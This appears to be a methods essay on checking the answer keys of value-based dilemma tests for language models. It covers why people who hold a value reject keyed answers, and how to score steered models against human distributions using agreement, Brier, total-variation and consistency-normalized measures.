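Ignoring direction, the gaps between GPT-4o's left-wing and right-wing personas are on average almost twice as large as those between left-wing and right-wing people. But the gaps for conformity and power are smaller than in people, and the gaps for benevolence and tradition are reversed. For example, the left-wing persona scored higher on tradition than the right-wing one.

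The two columns also come from different tests. The Europeans answered the PVQ, while the model rated replies to advice questions, so a point on one scale may not equal a point on the other. A fairer comparison would have left-wing and right-wing people rate the same replies that the model rated.

### Labels that come from readers

Other researchers ask people or models to recognize the value in a text. *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the main value in 1,000 short Russian texts, 100 for each value. Two models first labelled a large pool of texts, and the researchers kept the highest-scoring texts on which both models agreed. Two people then independently picked the most prominent value in each text. At least one person agreed with the two models' label for 95.0% of the texts, and both did for 61.1%.

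The 95% figure overstates agreement with the labels, since individual annotators agreed 78.1% of the time. If two people each independently have a 78.1% chance of agreeing, at least one will agree on about 95% of texts. A third annotator would raise the figure to about 99%, even if no one was more likely to agree. The texts are also easier than most because the researchers dropped those on which the two models disagreed.

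Chetvergov and colleagues say clearly that they are testing recognition, and their labels suit that purpose. Their results show that relying on a model to label options is risky. Across 20 models, the first answer matched the label 68.3% of the time, and the models mistook universalism for benevolence in 29.5% of the universalism texts.

### Medical triage

Labels from readers need more support when researchers use them to score decisions. In *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers*, Hu, Ray and colleagues (2024) wrote 62 medical triage scenarios in which a medic has to decide which patients to treat first. Each scenario tests a trait such as fairness, risk aversion or a preference for continuing to care for current patients. The scenario's author labelled which option showed a high or low level of the trait, and at least one other researcher reviewed the labels. Hu and colleagues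 intended the labels to be obvious from the traits' definitions, and left comparisons with human decision-makers to future work.

One of their examples shows why an obvious label still needs checking. A medic at a field hospital has six casualties and an inexperienced assistant. The medic can treat three patients, who would have a high chance of survival, and leave the other three to the assistant, with a low chance. Or the two can treat all six together, giving each a moderate chance. The first option is labeled as high risk aversion.

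A sound argument supports this label. If "high" means 90%, "moderate" means 50% and "low" means 10%, and each patient's survival is independent of the others', three patients survive on average under either plan. The standard deviation is about 0.7 patients when the medic splits them up and 1.2 when the two treat everyone together, so splitting them up makes the total more predictable. But a risk-averse medic may think about each patient's risk rather than the total, and refuse to leave three people with a 10% chance. If most risk-averse medics thought that way, the answer key would be backwards.

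Some traits have very few scenarios, so a single bad answer key can matter a great deal. Protocol focus, the tendency to stick to rules, has three. The best model in the 2024 study, a prompted version of Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, matched the labels 83.0% of the time when told to show high levels of the traits and 86.4% when told to show low levels. These figures measure agreement with the people who wrote the scenarios.

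*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) reused the same scenarios and labels to compare ways of steering models. Prompted general-purpose models averaged between 65.7% and 75.3%, while a model that ignored the instruction would get about 50%. The larger version of Kaleido, a model that estimates how relevant a value is to an option and whether the option supports it, scored highest, at 82.6%. Kaleido does much the same job as the person who wrote the labels, so its success suggests that the test rewards recognizing which trait an option is meant to show. A study of medics' own choices could show whether the test also rewards deciding as people with that trait do.

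### Real profiles without real choices

Measuring real people's values doesn't validate a test if those people never respond to its scenarios. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) started with 57-question PVQ profiles from 959 people in a nationally representative American sample. They selected 152 very different profiles and tried to make models give advice that fitted each one. A language model wrote the 1,501 scenarios, each with two short replies expressing different values. Three model judgments determined the labels, and another model rated how strongly the finished advice expressed each value.

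The researchers then correlated these ratings with the person's profile. The average correlation was .13 for an unmodified model, .37 when the prompt named the values that mattered most to that person in that situation, and .52 for the best method, which combined this prompt with extra training. Poole and Jahanbakhsh say they are not trying to predict what users would choose, so the lack of human choices isn't a failure by their own standard. But a high score shows only that a model rated the advice as matching the person's values, not that the person would follow it.

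In one study, 51 people rated how strongly the advice expressed various values, as a check on the model's ratings. The two sets of ratings correlated at .48. People noticed the personalization only slightly, rating the targeted values 0.19 points higher on a six-point scale when the prompt named them than when it didn't, even though the automatically measured correlation had nearly tripled. These results support using the model's ratings as a rough measure of the values readers see in the advice.

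In another study, 52 people completed the PVQ and then judged whether the advice in scenarios like these was logical. Since their values had been measured and they were already reading the dilemmas, the researchers could also have asked which of the two sides they would take, before showing them any advice. There were too few people to validate each of the 87 scenarios individually, but their answers pooled across scenarios could have shown whether people tend to choose the side labelled with the value they rank higher. *Knowing But Not Doing*, whose participants answered a scenario questionnaire after the PVQ, comes closer to this check.

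## When people who hold the value disagree about what it requires

In the invented results for the Saturday dilemma, 60 of the 200 holders of benevolence (30%) would finish the application instead of helping their friend. Some of them may agree with the item's author that benevolence calls for helping and still choose to stay at home, so the researcher needs to find out why they rejected the keyed answer before changing it.

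### Five reasons to finish the application

The table sorts the 60 holders by cause, with invented numbers.

| Cause | What a holder might say | Holders |
|---|---|---|
| Another beneficiary of the same value | "My children need me to get this job." | 9 |
| Different beliefs about the facts | "She can hire movers." | 8 |
| A rival value ranked higher here | "Helping would be kinder, but this is my career." | 14 |
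| Failure to act on one's own view | "I ought to help, but I know I wouldn't." | 5 |
| Inconsistent answering | "Is that what I said last week?" | 24 |

Only the nine parents disagree with the author about what benevolence requires. They think caring for the people close to them means providing for their children first. The eight who mention movers disagree about the friend's situation, and would help if they thought she had nobody else. The fourteen who put their career first on this Saturday accept that benevolence favors helping. They can still hold the value, because someone who generally ranks benevolence above achievement may not do so every time.

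On these figures, 30% of holders reject the key, but only 4.5% disagree about what the value requires. All 60 who reject it count against the key in the majority test, whatever their reasons, but those reasons matter when the researcher decides what to do with the item.

### Finding the cause

The researcher should first repeat the item, because there is little point in asking people to explain an answer they would not give again. Suppose that a week or two later, 12 of the 60 switch to helping and 12 of the other 140 switch to the application. The keyed rate is still 70%, and 88% of holders gave the same answer twice.

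We would expect 24 switches if 48 of the 200 holders had in effect tossed a coin each time. About 12 of those coin-tossers would choose the application both times by chance. So the 48 people who actually chose the application twice probably include about 12 with no settled view, which leaves 36 who prefer it. By the same reasoning, 116 people have a settled preference for helping, so 76% of holders with a settled view would help. The coin-tossing model is a simplification, since people who lean one way without being sure would switch less often, and it would take more of them to produce 24 switches.

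The next step is to ask people who gave the same answer twice two questions: what benevolence requires here, and what a person should do. Both questions reveal the study's purpose, so they have to come after everyone has finished all the items. These are the patterns to look for among people who would finish the application.

| What does benevolence require here? | What should a person do? | Likely cause |
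|---|---|---|
| Help | Help | Failure to act on one's own view |
| Help | Finish the application | A rival value ranked higher |
| Finish the application | Finish the application | Another beneficiary, or different facts |

The people who chose "help" are worth asking too. If many of the 140 are like Ruth, who would help but thinks a person should finish the application, the item passes partly because people who hold the value find it hard to refuse.

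To separate the two causes in the last row, the researcher can settle the disputed fact by adding a sentence such as "Nobody else can come, and she can't afford movers." People who rejected the key because they pictured movers should now choose to help. But the sentence also increases the friend's need, which could persuade people who never thought about movers. To check for this, the researcher can ask people beforehand how likely the friend is to find other help. If those who already assumed she had nobody switch as often as those who assumed she had plenty of help, the sentence did not work by correcting their beliefs.

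Giving each wording to a separate random group of new people who hold the value shows how many choices depend on the fact. If 70% help under the old wording and 82% under the new one, the difference is 12 points. With 200 people per version, the margin of error for that difference is about 8 points.

Changing who depends on the job works in a similar way. One version can say that the applicant has two children to support, and another that the applicant has no dependents. A parent who chose to finish the application for the children's sake should choose to help in the second version. A parent who still chooses to finish it probably had another reason and mentioned the children because that sounded better.

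The version with the children also tests whether holders disagreed about the value in the first place. The original item doesn't mention children, so the parents and the author may have pictured different people. If nearly all holders say that benevolence favors the application once they read about the children, they agree about the value and the original item was unclear. If they still disagree about what benevolence requires after reading about the same two children, they disagree about the value.

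The researcher should also ask people to explain their choices in their own words, and have two readers sort the explanations without seeing anyone's value scores. The explanations can reveal causes that the item's author didn't anticipate, such as a bad back. They are weaker evidence than people's choices on a changed version of the item, because people don't always know what influenced them.

Finally, a real difference of interpretation should show up in more than one item. The researcher can write four new dilemmas in which a friend's needs conflict with a dependent's, and see whether the same people favor the dependent each time. Suppose 20% of holders favor the dependent on each item. If the four choices were unrelated, only about one holder in 600 would do so all four times. If 25 out of 200 do, they are a stable subgroup, and the researcher should compare their value profiles with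 the other holders'. If the subgroup scores higher on achievement or security, a rival value may explain the pattern. If the profiles match, a different understanding of benevolence is more likely.

### The acts people take as examples of a value

Psychologists call the concrete acts that people see as examples of a value its instantiations. In *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, Hanel, Maio and colleagues (2018) asked 630 people, mostly students, in Brazil, India and the United Kingdom to describe typical situations in which a value matters, including who is there and what they do. Each person described situations for four of the 23 values studied, so about 25 to 45 people per country answered for each value.

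People rarely gave the same examples. Across all 23 values, Brazilian participants produced only seven examples that at least half of them mentioned, and British participants also produced seven. Indian participants produced none, though the researchers suspect that many of the students there did not know English well enough to answer open questions. Three of the values, helpfulness, loyalty and honesty, were forms of benevolence. In no country did at least half the participants mention the same example of loyalty, and the only example of helpfulness mentioned that often was "work", in Brazil.

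In a second study, 427 Brazilian and 250 British students saw examples of this kind and picked the value that each one promotes most from a list of six. Hanel and colleagues counted an example as matched if students chose the intended value significantly more often than any other answer. Brazilian students matched 94 of 138 examples and British students 110 of 137. Students in both countries could often match examples that were more typical of the other country. British students, for instance, matched 37 of the 56 examples more typical of Brazil.

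So people can recognize an act as an example of a value even if they wouldn't have thought of it themselves. This is another reason annotators may approve an answer key that holders don't follow. A holder with a free Saturday may think of benevolence as visiting a sick aunt, and not see the friend's request as a test of it.

People can give different examples of a value without disagreeing about what it requires. Someone who thinks of recycling and someone who thinks of saving water can each do both. Hanel and colleagues also didn't select people who held the values, so their results don't show how often holders disagree. Their closest evidence of disagreement is five examples that people in the two countries matched to values very differently. For "customer service", 83% of British students chose helpfulness, compared with 21% of Brazilians, most of whom chose social justice. But people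 could pick only one value, so the Brazilians may have thought that customer service was helpful too.

How typical an example is can affect whether people apply the value at all. *Applying the Value of Equality Unequally* (Maio, Hahn and colleagues, 2009) reports four experiments in which students considered either a typical or an atypical case of unequal treatment at work. In the first, one group spent seven minutes listing reasons why equality matters when choosing between a male and a female candidate, and another did the same for a left-handed and a right-handed candidate. A third group listed reasons for liking their favorite drink. Everyone then rated the importance of equality.

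In what seemed to be a separate study, the students joined a red or a blue team and divided points between the two teams. They had a selfish reason to favor their own team, because its points would affect their starting score in a quiz. The table shows how much they favored it, from 0 for equal treatment to 72 for the maximum.

| Typical and atypical cases | People | After typical case | After atypical case | No case |
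|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women; left-handers | 90 | 34 | 54 | 55 |
| Women; left-handers (short story) | 60 | 13 | 30 | 43 |
| Black applicant; applicant with an eye patch | 60 | 27 | 52 | 53 |
| Black applicant; left-handed applicant | 77 | 23 | 36 | Not tested |

Each time, students shared the points more equally after the typical case, although they rated equality no more important than the other groups did. In separate samples, nearly everyone had judged both kinds of discrimination unacceptable. So the students seem to have agreed about the value and what it forbids, but differed in whether they applied it to the next task. The groups were small and the fourth experiment's result was barely statistically significant, but the same pattern appeared with different examples.

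Given these results, holders may reject the key on a split item because the act is an unusual example of the value and they don't think of the value when they choose. If so, most of them will agree, when asked, that the value requires the keyed act. Earlier items may also affect answers to later ones, which is another reason to vary the order.

The experiments also show why people's stated reasons need checking. When Maio and colleagues asked the students about the two tasks, those included in the analysis saw no connection between them. In the fourth experiment, students rated the earlier story's relevance to their decisions below 3 out of 10, even though the kind of story they had read affected how they divided the points.

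Some disagreements about a value concern what it covers. Maio and colleagues give the example of sanctity of life, which some people apply to abortion but not to capital punishment, while others do the reverse. Asking two such people what sanctity of life requires would reveal the difference, and stating more facts would probably not remove it.

### Consequentialists and the footbridge

Philosophers who accept a moral theory have usually thought about what it requires, so we might expect them to agree on that more than other people who hold the theory. Consequentialism is the view that whether an act is right depends on its consequences. In the footbridge case, pushing a man off a bridge to his death will save five people on the track below. An item's author would probably mark "push" as the consequentialist answer, because one death is a better outcome than five.

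In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, academic philosophers answered a question about whether one ought to push a man off a footbridge to save five people on the track below. PhilPeople's *Survey Results* show that of 1,740 respondents, 22% accepted or leaned toward pushing and 56% toward not pushing, while the rest were undecided or gave another answer. The figures below cover respondents who took a side on both the footbridge case and consequentialism.

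| | Push | Don't push | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept consequentialism | 230 (48%) | 252 (52%) | 482 |
| Reject consequentialism | 115 (14%) | 730 (86%) | 845 |

These figures probably concern consequentialism, but this is an inference. Three of PhilPeople's cross-tabulations each have 1,327 respondents, which fits the survey's question about three moral theories (consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics). These figures come from the only one of the three in which people who accept the theory are more likely to push than people who reject it.

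The footbridge case separates the groups very well, with a gap of 34 points, but it doesn't pass the majority test. The 95% confidence interval for the consequentialists' keyed rate runs from about 43% to 52%, so it isn't clear whether most would push.

Several of the causes found in the Saturday dilemma could also explain this split. Some consequentialists may doubt the stated facts, or worry about what would happen if people expected strangers to push them off bridges. Others may only lean toward consequentialism and also give weight to a rival value, a person's right not to be killed. Failure to act on one's own view cannot explain the split, because the survey asked what one ought to do. Question order had a small effect. Among philosophers who took a side, 31% chose to push when the footbridge case came before a related trolley problem, compared with 25% when it came after.

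Consequentialists also disagree about the theory itself. Some judge each act by its own results. Others ask which general rules would have the best results if people followed them, and a rule against pushing people off bridges would probably do well. A philosopher in the second group who refuses to push is following consequentialism as she understands it. The survey doesn't show how many of the 252 belong to this group, but asking them "What does consequentialism require here?" would help find out.

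### Who settles what a value requires

When holders really do disagree about what a value requires, the item's author can count their answers, consult an authority or judge the arguments.

Counting fits the purpose of a key and prevents the author from deciding alone. The main objection is that people often fail to live up to their own values. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) compared ethics professors with two other groups. The ethicists expressed somewhat stricter views on some issues, such as eating meat and giving to charity, but did not behave significantly better on any issue. The published version (Schwitzgebel, 2014) says more cautiously that the ethicists' behavior was not "unequivocally better" on any issue. The connection between the ethicists' views and behavior was strongest for voting and weakest for charitable donation.

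If most people who believe in giving generously give very little, it does not follow that generosity requires very little. This objection applies only to inferring what a value requires from what its holders do. The researcher can instead ask holders "What does benevolence require here?" and count their answers. The ethics professors stated stricter views than other people but behaved no better, which suggests that an answer key based on what holders say a value requires can differ from one based on what they do.

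Most people who hold a value can still be wrong about what it requires. For example, people who valued equality could once agree that it did not extend to women's votes. No survey can rule out this kind of error, but it is a problem only if the test's author claims to know what equality truly requires. If the author only predicts what holders choose, the majority can't be wrong about that, and the answer key should change when their answers do. The majority's answer can also vary from place to place, as the customer service example suggests. This problem is less serious, since the author can easily say which population the key describes.

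An authority can be more suitable than a count of people's choices when a value depends on an institution. If a religious tradition requires fasting on a certain day, its texts or clergy are better evidence of the requirement than the number of members who skip breakfast, since many who eat would agree that they have broken the fast. Benevolence has no comparable authority. The closest for this test is Schwartz's definition, which makes both the friend and the children relevant but doesn't settle whose needs come first.

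Moral philosophers could offer a view on the friend and the children, but the footbridge results suggest that they might disagree too. Their conduct is a weaker reason not to rely on them, because an ethicist who gives little to charity may still understand generosity well, just as a doctor who smokes may know exactly what smoking does. Experts are especially useful for pointing out considerations that the item's author has missed, such as the difference between judging acts and judging rules.

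The case for relying on argument is that the number of people who accept a reason doesn't determine whether it is good. The parents may be right because a friend can ask other people for help and small children cannot. If that argument is sound, it is sound even if only nine holders in 200 accept it. But somebody has to decide which argument is best. If the author decides, the answer key is again the author's opinion, which asking holders was supposed to prevent.

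The philosopher W. B. Gallie gave a reason to think some of these arguments will never end. *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) describes concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice, whose proper use people dispute endlessly, with good reasons on several sides. Each concept describes something people value and is complex enough that people can weigh its parts differently. Gallie also required that the rivals all claim to follow the same example, since otherwise they might just be using one word for different things.

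Tradition fits this description well. Two members of a church may both claim to follow its founders and disagree about what that means today. Benevolence is complex enough, but it has no obvious founding example, so the dispute about the friend and the children may be easier to settle than the disputes Gallie described. Gallie still thought arguing was useful in such disputes, because rival interpretations can help people criticize their own.

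To use arguments without judging them, the researcher can show holders the best case for each side, at equal length, and ask them again what benevolence requires. If most of those who disagreed with the parents change their minds, they had probably not considered the children's claim. If few people in either group change their minds, the disagreement is likely to last. The better-written argument may persuade more people, whichever side it supports, so the researcher should have several people write each side.

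For most value-decision items, the answer key should match what most people who hold the value chose or, if the item is about giving advice, what most of them think a person should do. Texts and experts should come first only where holders accept their authority. An author who thinks the majority is mistaken can publish the argument alongside the results, but shouldn't present a key based on that argument as one that holders have confirmed.

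### What to do with a split item

The following rule applies once at least a fifth of holders reject a key. In each step, "most" means more than half of the holders with a settled preference for the unkeyed option. Both cutoffs are judgments that the researcher should record in advance.

1. If retest agreement is close to what chance would produce at that keyed rate, drop the item.
2. If most of these holders had different facts in mind, rewrite the item to state the fact.
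3. If most of them were thinking of another beneficiary, rewrite the item so that only one person's welfare depends on benevolence. If the conflict between beneficiaries is what the item is meant to test, and a stable subgroup makes the same choice on other items, subdivide it by interpretation and give each interpretation its own key.
4. If most of them ranked a rival value higher, keep the item if it passes both the discrimination and majority tests. If most holders reject the key, rewrite the item so that the keyed option requires a smaller sacrifice, or use it only in a total score that the researcher compares with people's totals.
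5. If most of them failed to act on their own view, keep the item and publish holders' answers to both "would" and "should". The developer can then choose which one the model ought to match.
6. If no single cause explains most of the rejections, keep the item if it passes both tests, and publish its keyed rate. Otherwise drop it.

A rewritten item is a new item, so it needs testing on new people. Rewriting can also go too far. An author who removes every good reason to finish the application will produce another item like the one about holding a door open.

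Dividing holders by interpretation takes a large sample, especially when an interpretation is rare. With nine such parents in every 200 holders, a researcher would need about 1,100 holders to find 50 who share those parents' interpretation. If a quarter of holders shared it, 200 would be enough. The researcher should also define the interpretations before testing the new keys, because sorting people by their answers can make any split disappear.

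In the invented results, 36 holders have a settled preference for the application. Fourteen of them rank a rival value higher, nine are thinking of their children, eight assume different facts and five would fail to act on their own view. No cause accounts for more than half of these preferences, and the item passes both tests, so the researcher should keep it. Stating in the item that nobody else can help would change the choices of at most eight of these holders, which would raise the keyed rate from 70% to no more than 74%. It would probably also persuade some of the comparison group, so the gap between the groups might not grow.

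## Scoring a steered model when holders are split

Suppose a developer steers a model toward benevolence, gives it the Saturday dilemma 100 times, and gets "help" every time, while only 70% of holders chose "help". The model's result is perfect if it should make the choice most holders make, but 30 points too high if it should choose "help" as often as they do. Choosing a score means choosing between these two targets.

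### Agreement with a random holder

One obvious score is how often the model gives the same answer as a holder drawn at random. Let *p* be the holders' keyed rate and *q* the model's, which is the share of its runs that choose the key. The two agree if both choose the key, which has probability *pq*, or if both reject it, which has probability (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*). So

expected agreement = *pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*).

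When 70% of holders choose the key (*p* = 0.7), a model that always chooses it scores 0.70. A model that chooses it in 70% of runs scores 0.7² + 0.3², or 0.58. This second model agrees with holders as often as two randomly drawn holders agree with each other, yet it scores 0.12 lower than the model that always chooses the key.

We can see why by rewriting the formula as (1 − *p*) + (2*p* − 1)*q*, which is 0.3 + 0.4*q* here. Each 10-point increase in the model's keyed rate adds 4 points of agreement, up to a keyed rate of 100%. So on any item where most holders choose the key, a model can raise its score by exaggerating their preference. If only 45% of holders choose the key, the model that scores best never chooses it. A developer who trains a model to maximize agreement will therefore push it toward always or never choosing the key, however narrow the majority.

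The incentive disappears if the model gives a probability and the researcher squares the error. If the model gives a probability *q* that a holder will help, its penalty is (1 − *q*)² when the holder helps and *q*² when the holder doesn't. If a share *p* of holders help, the average penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is smallest when *q* equals *p*. For the Saturday dilemma, it is 0.21 when *q* is 70%, 0.25 when *q* is 50% and 0.30 when *q* is 100%. This average is the Brier score, which meteorologists have long used to grade rain forecasts.

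### Four scores compared

The table adds three other scores and a third model, which chooses the key in half of its runs. Each model is assumed to have chosen the key half the time before steering, like the comparison group.

| | Always chooses the key | Chooses it 70% of the time | Chooses it 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyed rate | 100% | 70% | 50% |
| Agreement with a random holder | 70% | 58% | 50% |
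| Distance from the holders (total variation) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Shift from the unsteered rate ÷ human difference | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of proportions. With two options, it is the difference between the rates at which the model and the holders choose the key. By this score, the matching model ranks best and the model that always helps ranks worst, below even a model that steering did not change. The ranking is the same on any two-option item where between 50% and 75% of holders choose the key.

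*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) uses total variation to score how well models reproduce the survey answers of groups such as Democrats or women. One baseline puts all the probability on the group's most common answer. Its average distance was 0.71, compared with 0.36 for treating all the options as equally likely. The 0.71 looks too high, since it would mean that on average only 29% of a group chose its most common answer. On a four-point scale, which part of the data uses, a group with a 29% top answer would be much closer than 0.36 to an even split. It is still plausible that the most-common-answer baseline does worse than the equal-probability one.

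If 70% of holders help, a model that helps in 40% of runs and a model that helps in every run are both 0.30 away from the holders' rate, so the distance alone doesn't show whether a model helps less or more often than the holders do.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) lists several other distance measures, including Jensen–Shannon divergence. This measure averages the two distributions and calculates how far each one is from the average, on a scale from 0 to 1 in bits. It gives 0.03 for the model that helps half the time and 0.17 for the one that always helps. The model that always helps is 1.5 times as far from the holders as the other by total variation, but more than five times as far by Jensen–Shannon divergence. This is because Jensen–Shannon divergence heavily penalizes a model for never giving an answer that 30% of people give.

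The last row of the table compares the effect of steering with the difference between holders and the comparison group. Steering moves the model from 50% to 100%, a shift of 50 points, which is 2.5 times the 20-point difference between the two groups. The other three scores don't use the unsteered rate, so they can't show that steering changed anything.

The ratio is easy to misread, though. If the unsteered model already chose "help" in 90% of runs, moving to 100% gives a ratio of 0.5, which suggests weak steering even though the model is still 30 points above the holders. The 95% confidence interval for the human difference runs from 10.6 to 29.4 points, so the ratio of 2.5 could be anywhere from 1.7 to 4.7, before allowing for error in the model's own rates. The human difference also depends on whom the researcher recruited. With the planning figures given earlier, the top third on benevolence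 differs by 22 points from the bottom third and by 16 from everyone else, so the same 50-point shift would give a ratio of 2.3 or 3.1.

It is safer to calculate the ratio in percentage points, where no gap can exceed 100, than in standard deviations. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), a language model imitated real people, and both went through the same experiments. In one experiment, all 513 simulated people in one condition chose an option, but only 1 of 539 in the other did. The effect was 32 standard deviations, compared with 0.33 for the real participants. It was so large because almost all the simulated people in each condition gave the same answer, which made the standard deviation close to zero.

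### What the model should match

A developer may want the model to behave like an ideal adherent of the value, one particular holder, or the population of holders.

**An ideal adherent** acts on the value in every situation that calls for it, so the keyed rate is the right score for a model steered to act like one. Sorensen and colleagues would call this steerable pluralism, in which a model's answers follow from an assigned perspective. They note that an ethical framework may allow only one faithful answer to a dilemma, even if a population would disagree about it.

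There is a good case for this target. Someone who tells a model to be benevolent usually wants the value to show clearly and predictably. In the invented results, the 30% of holders who rejected the key included people who gave a different answer a week later and people who admitted that they ought to help but wouldn't. A developer has no obvious reason to reproduce either kind of answer. A clear expression of the value is also easier to detect, which helps if the test is meant to show whether the steering worked.

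The ideal answer has to come from someone other than the item's author. Suppose the item is about helping someone move. If 90% of holders answer "helping" when asked what benevolence requires, their answers support a target of 100%, even though only 70% of them would help. If holders are split on that question too, a model that often chooses the keyed answer shows only that it agrees with the author. The test also needs some items where nearly all holders would refuse to help, such as one where the move falls on the day of a sister's funeral, because otherwise a model that says yes to every request would get a perfect score.

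A perfect keyed rate may not mean that the model is applying the value. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), which studies models that make decisions under an organization's policy, describes faithfulness as adopting the policy and not just copying its surface outputs. In one of the areas studied, models were about equally accurate in their decisions even though they differed greatly in how well their decision process fitted the policy. Changing a relevant fact in the item helps test whether the model is applying the value. For example, if the friend already has four helpers, a model that gives weight to the friend's welfare should be more willing to finish the application.

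When a model acts for **one particular holder**, for example by answering Ruth's messages while she is at work, its choices should agree with hers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts such personalization as steerable pluralism too, because the developer steers the model to one user's values.

For this target, always choosing the key can be the right policy. If the model has no information about Ruth except that she holds benevolence, answering "help" gives it a 70% chance of being right, while choosing at random with 70/30 odds gives it 58%. Agreement is a fair score for such guesses. But the 70% isn't evidence that the model resembles holders, because always choosing the key requires no information about any individual holder. To do better, the model needs more information about the person. If it could identify the nine holders who would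 put their children first, for instance, it would match 149 of the 200, or 74.5%.

**The population of holders** is the target when a model simulates survey respondents or a community, and the score is the distance between the model's distribution of choices and theirs. Sorensen and colleagues call this distributional pluralism. They also give a reason to want it outside simulations, since unfairness can increase when many decision makers rely on one algorithm. If a million users left the Saturday decision to a model that always chooses helping, all of them would spend the day carrying boxes, whereas about 300,000 of a million holders would finish the application.

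Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that matching a population has drawbacks. A model that gives each opinion as often as people do will also repeat common harmful opinions, and random variation is unwelcome where a developer needs tight control. A user who asks twice about the same Saturday will probably be annoyed to get two different answers. Part of the holders' 30% is also noise. Among holders with a settled preference, an estimated 76% would help, so a developer could reasonably aim for 76%. The shift ratio also belongs with the target of matching a population, because its standard is what people do. Under that standard a ratio far above 1 counts as a fault, though someone who wants an ideal adherent may be pleased with 2.5.

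### Split groups and inconsistent people

All four scores depend on the holders' keyed rate, which is the same whether holders disagree with one another or each holder chooses inconsistently. The table shows the two extreme cases described earlier at a keyed rate of 70%.

| | 70% always help, 30% never do | Everyone helps with 70% probability each time |
|---|---|---|
| Holders' keyed rate | 70% | 70% |
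| Retest agreement | 100% | 58% |
| One holder's keyed rate over many repeats | 100% or 0% | 70% |
| Best possible agreement with a holder the model knows perfectly | 100% | 70% |

If 70% of holders' answers are to help, a model that helps in 70% of runs has a distance of zero from the group. The model behaves like each holder if they all help about 70% of the time, but like none of them if some always help and the rest never do. The researcher needs retest agreement to tell these cases apart.

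If each holder chooses consistently, a helper is 0.30 from the group's distribution and a non-helper is 0.70 from it, so the average holder's distance is 0.42. The model that always helps is closer, at 0.30. This shows that a single respondent, human or not, will usually score badly against a standard meant for populations, but it doesn't count in the model's favor.

The last row of the table affects any comparison with one holder. When everyone answers at random with 70/30 odds, people match their own earlier answers 58% of the time, but a model that always says "help" matches them 70% of the time. It does better because it doesn't add any randomness of its own. Retest agreement is therefore not a ceiling on how well a model can do. On a two-option item with average retest agreement *R*, the ceiling lies between

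*R* and (1 + √(2*R* − 1)) ÷ 2,

provided that people's inclinations stay the same and their two answers are otherwise unrelated. The invented holders' retest agreement was 88%, which puts the ceiling between 88% and 94%.

### What repeated runs can stand for

A hundred runs of one model with one prompt give an estimate of how likely that model is to choose each option. They don't represent a hundred people, because the runs share the same training and instructions and differ only in the random sampling of words. More runs narrow the interval around the keyed rate, but they don't show whether another wording of the prompt or a later version of the model would give a different rate.

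Even that rate depends on the settings. Temperature controls how much randomness there is in the choice of each word. At a temperature of zero, a model that puts 70% of its probability on "help" will choose it practically every time, so it would look like an exaggerated holder only because of the setting. A keyed rate of 50% can also mislead. If the model always picks the first option and the researcher swaps the order halfway through, the model will appear split between the friend and the application.

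How the researcher asks for the answers also matters. Meister and colleagues compared three methods: reading the probabilities the model assigns to the answer letters, having it write out 30 answers from the group, and asking it to state the percentages. The average distances for GPT-4 were 0.55, 0.28 and 0.23. They also told a model how biased a coin was. Its probabilities for heads and tails were badly off, but it could state the bias and write out a realistic series of flips. These models are now old, so the figures may not apply to current ones. But stating how a group would answer is still different from choosing an answer. A model that correctly states that 70% of benevolent people would help may still choose "help" every time itself, so the researcher has to collect a steered model's choices to find out what it does.

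A small sample of answers can also show a distance between two distributions that are identical. Meister and colleagues found that 30 answers drawn from a group's true distribution were still 0.115 away from it on average. For the Saturday dilemma, 30 runs of a model that matches the holders' distribution would measure about 0.07 away from it.

To simulate a population, the researcher has to change the prompt from one simulated person to the next. The researcher can describe 200 different holders, run each description several times, and treat differences between descriptions as differences between people. Differences between runs of the same description then represent one person's inconsistency, but the match is poor because the runs vary less than people do. Park and colleagues ran simulations of 200 people twice and got the same survey answer about 95% of the time, while the people themselves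 repeated 80% of their answers after two weeks. In games played for money, two runs of a simulation made the same choice nearly 90% of the time, while people repeated their choices about half the time.

### Dividing by people's own consistency

A simulation of a particular person can hardly be blamed for missing answers that the person would not repeat. Park and colleagues allowed for this in their study of 1,052 American adults. Each participant had a two-hour interview with an AI interviewer and answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, among other tests. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. A language model read each person's interview and predicted that person's answers. The researchers then calculated

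normalized accuracy = the simulation's accuracy ÷ the person's own retest agreement.

A value of 1 means that the simulation predicts people's answers as well as those people repeat them. The 2024 version of the study, which used GPT-4o, reported 0.85 for the General Social Survey. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* explains this figure correctly but also reports a "66% correlation" for the economic games. That figure appears to be normalized, because the revised paper gives a correlation of .51 for the same simulations before normalization and .66 after.

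The revision, which mainly uses Claude Opus 5.5, no longer leads with normalized accuracy. Park and colleagues now report raw accuracy beside participants' retest agreement of 79.5% and leave the ratio of the two to an appendix. This is an improvement, because the ratio makes weak predictions look strong. Predicting the sample's most common answer for everyone, which requires no knowledge of any individual, was right 59.3% of the time. The last column below, calculated from their figures, shows how much of the gap between that baseline and participants' retest agreement each method closed.

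| Method | Accuracy | Normalized accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | About 0.75 | 0% |
| GPT-4o, given demographic details | 56.2% | 0.71 | Below 0% |
| GPT-4o, given the interview | 65.6% | 0.83 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |

A normalized accuracy of 0.71 sounds respectable, but here it belongs to a method that did worse than ignoring who the person was.

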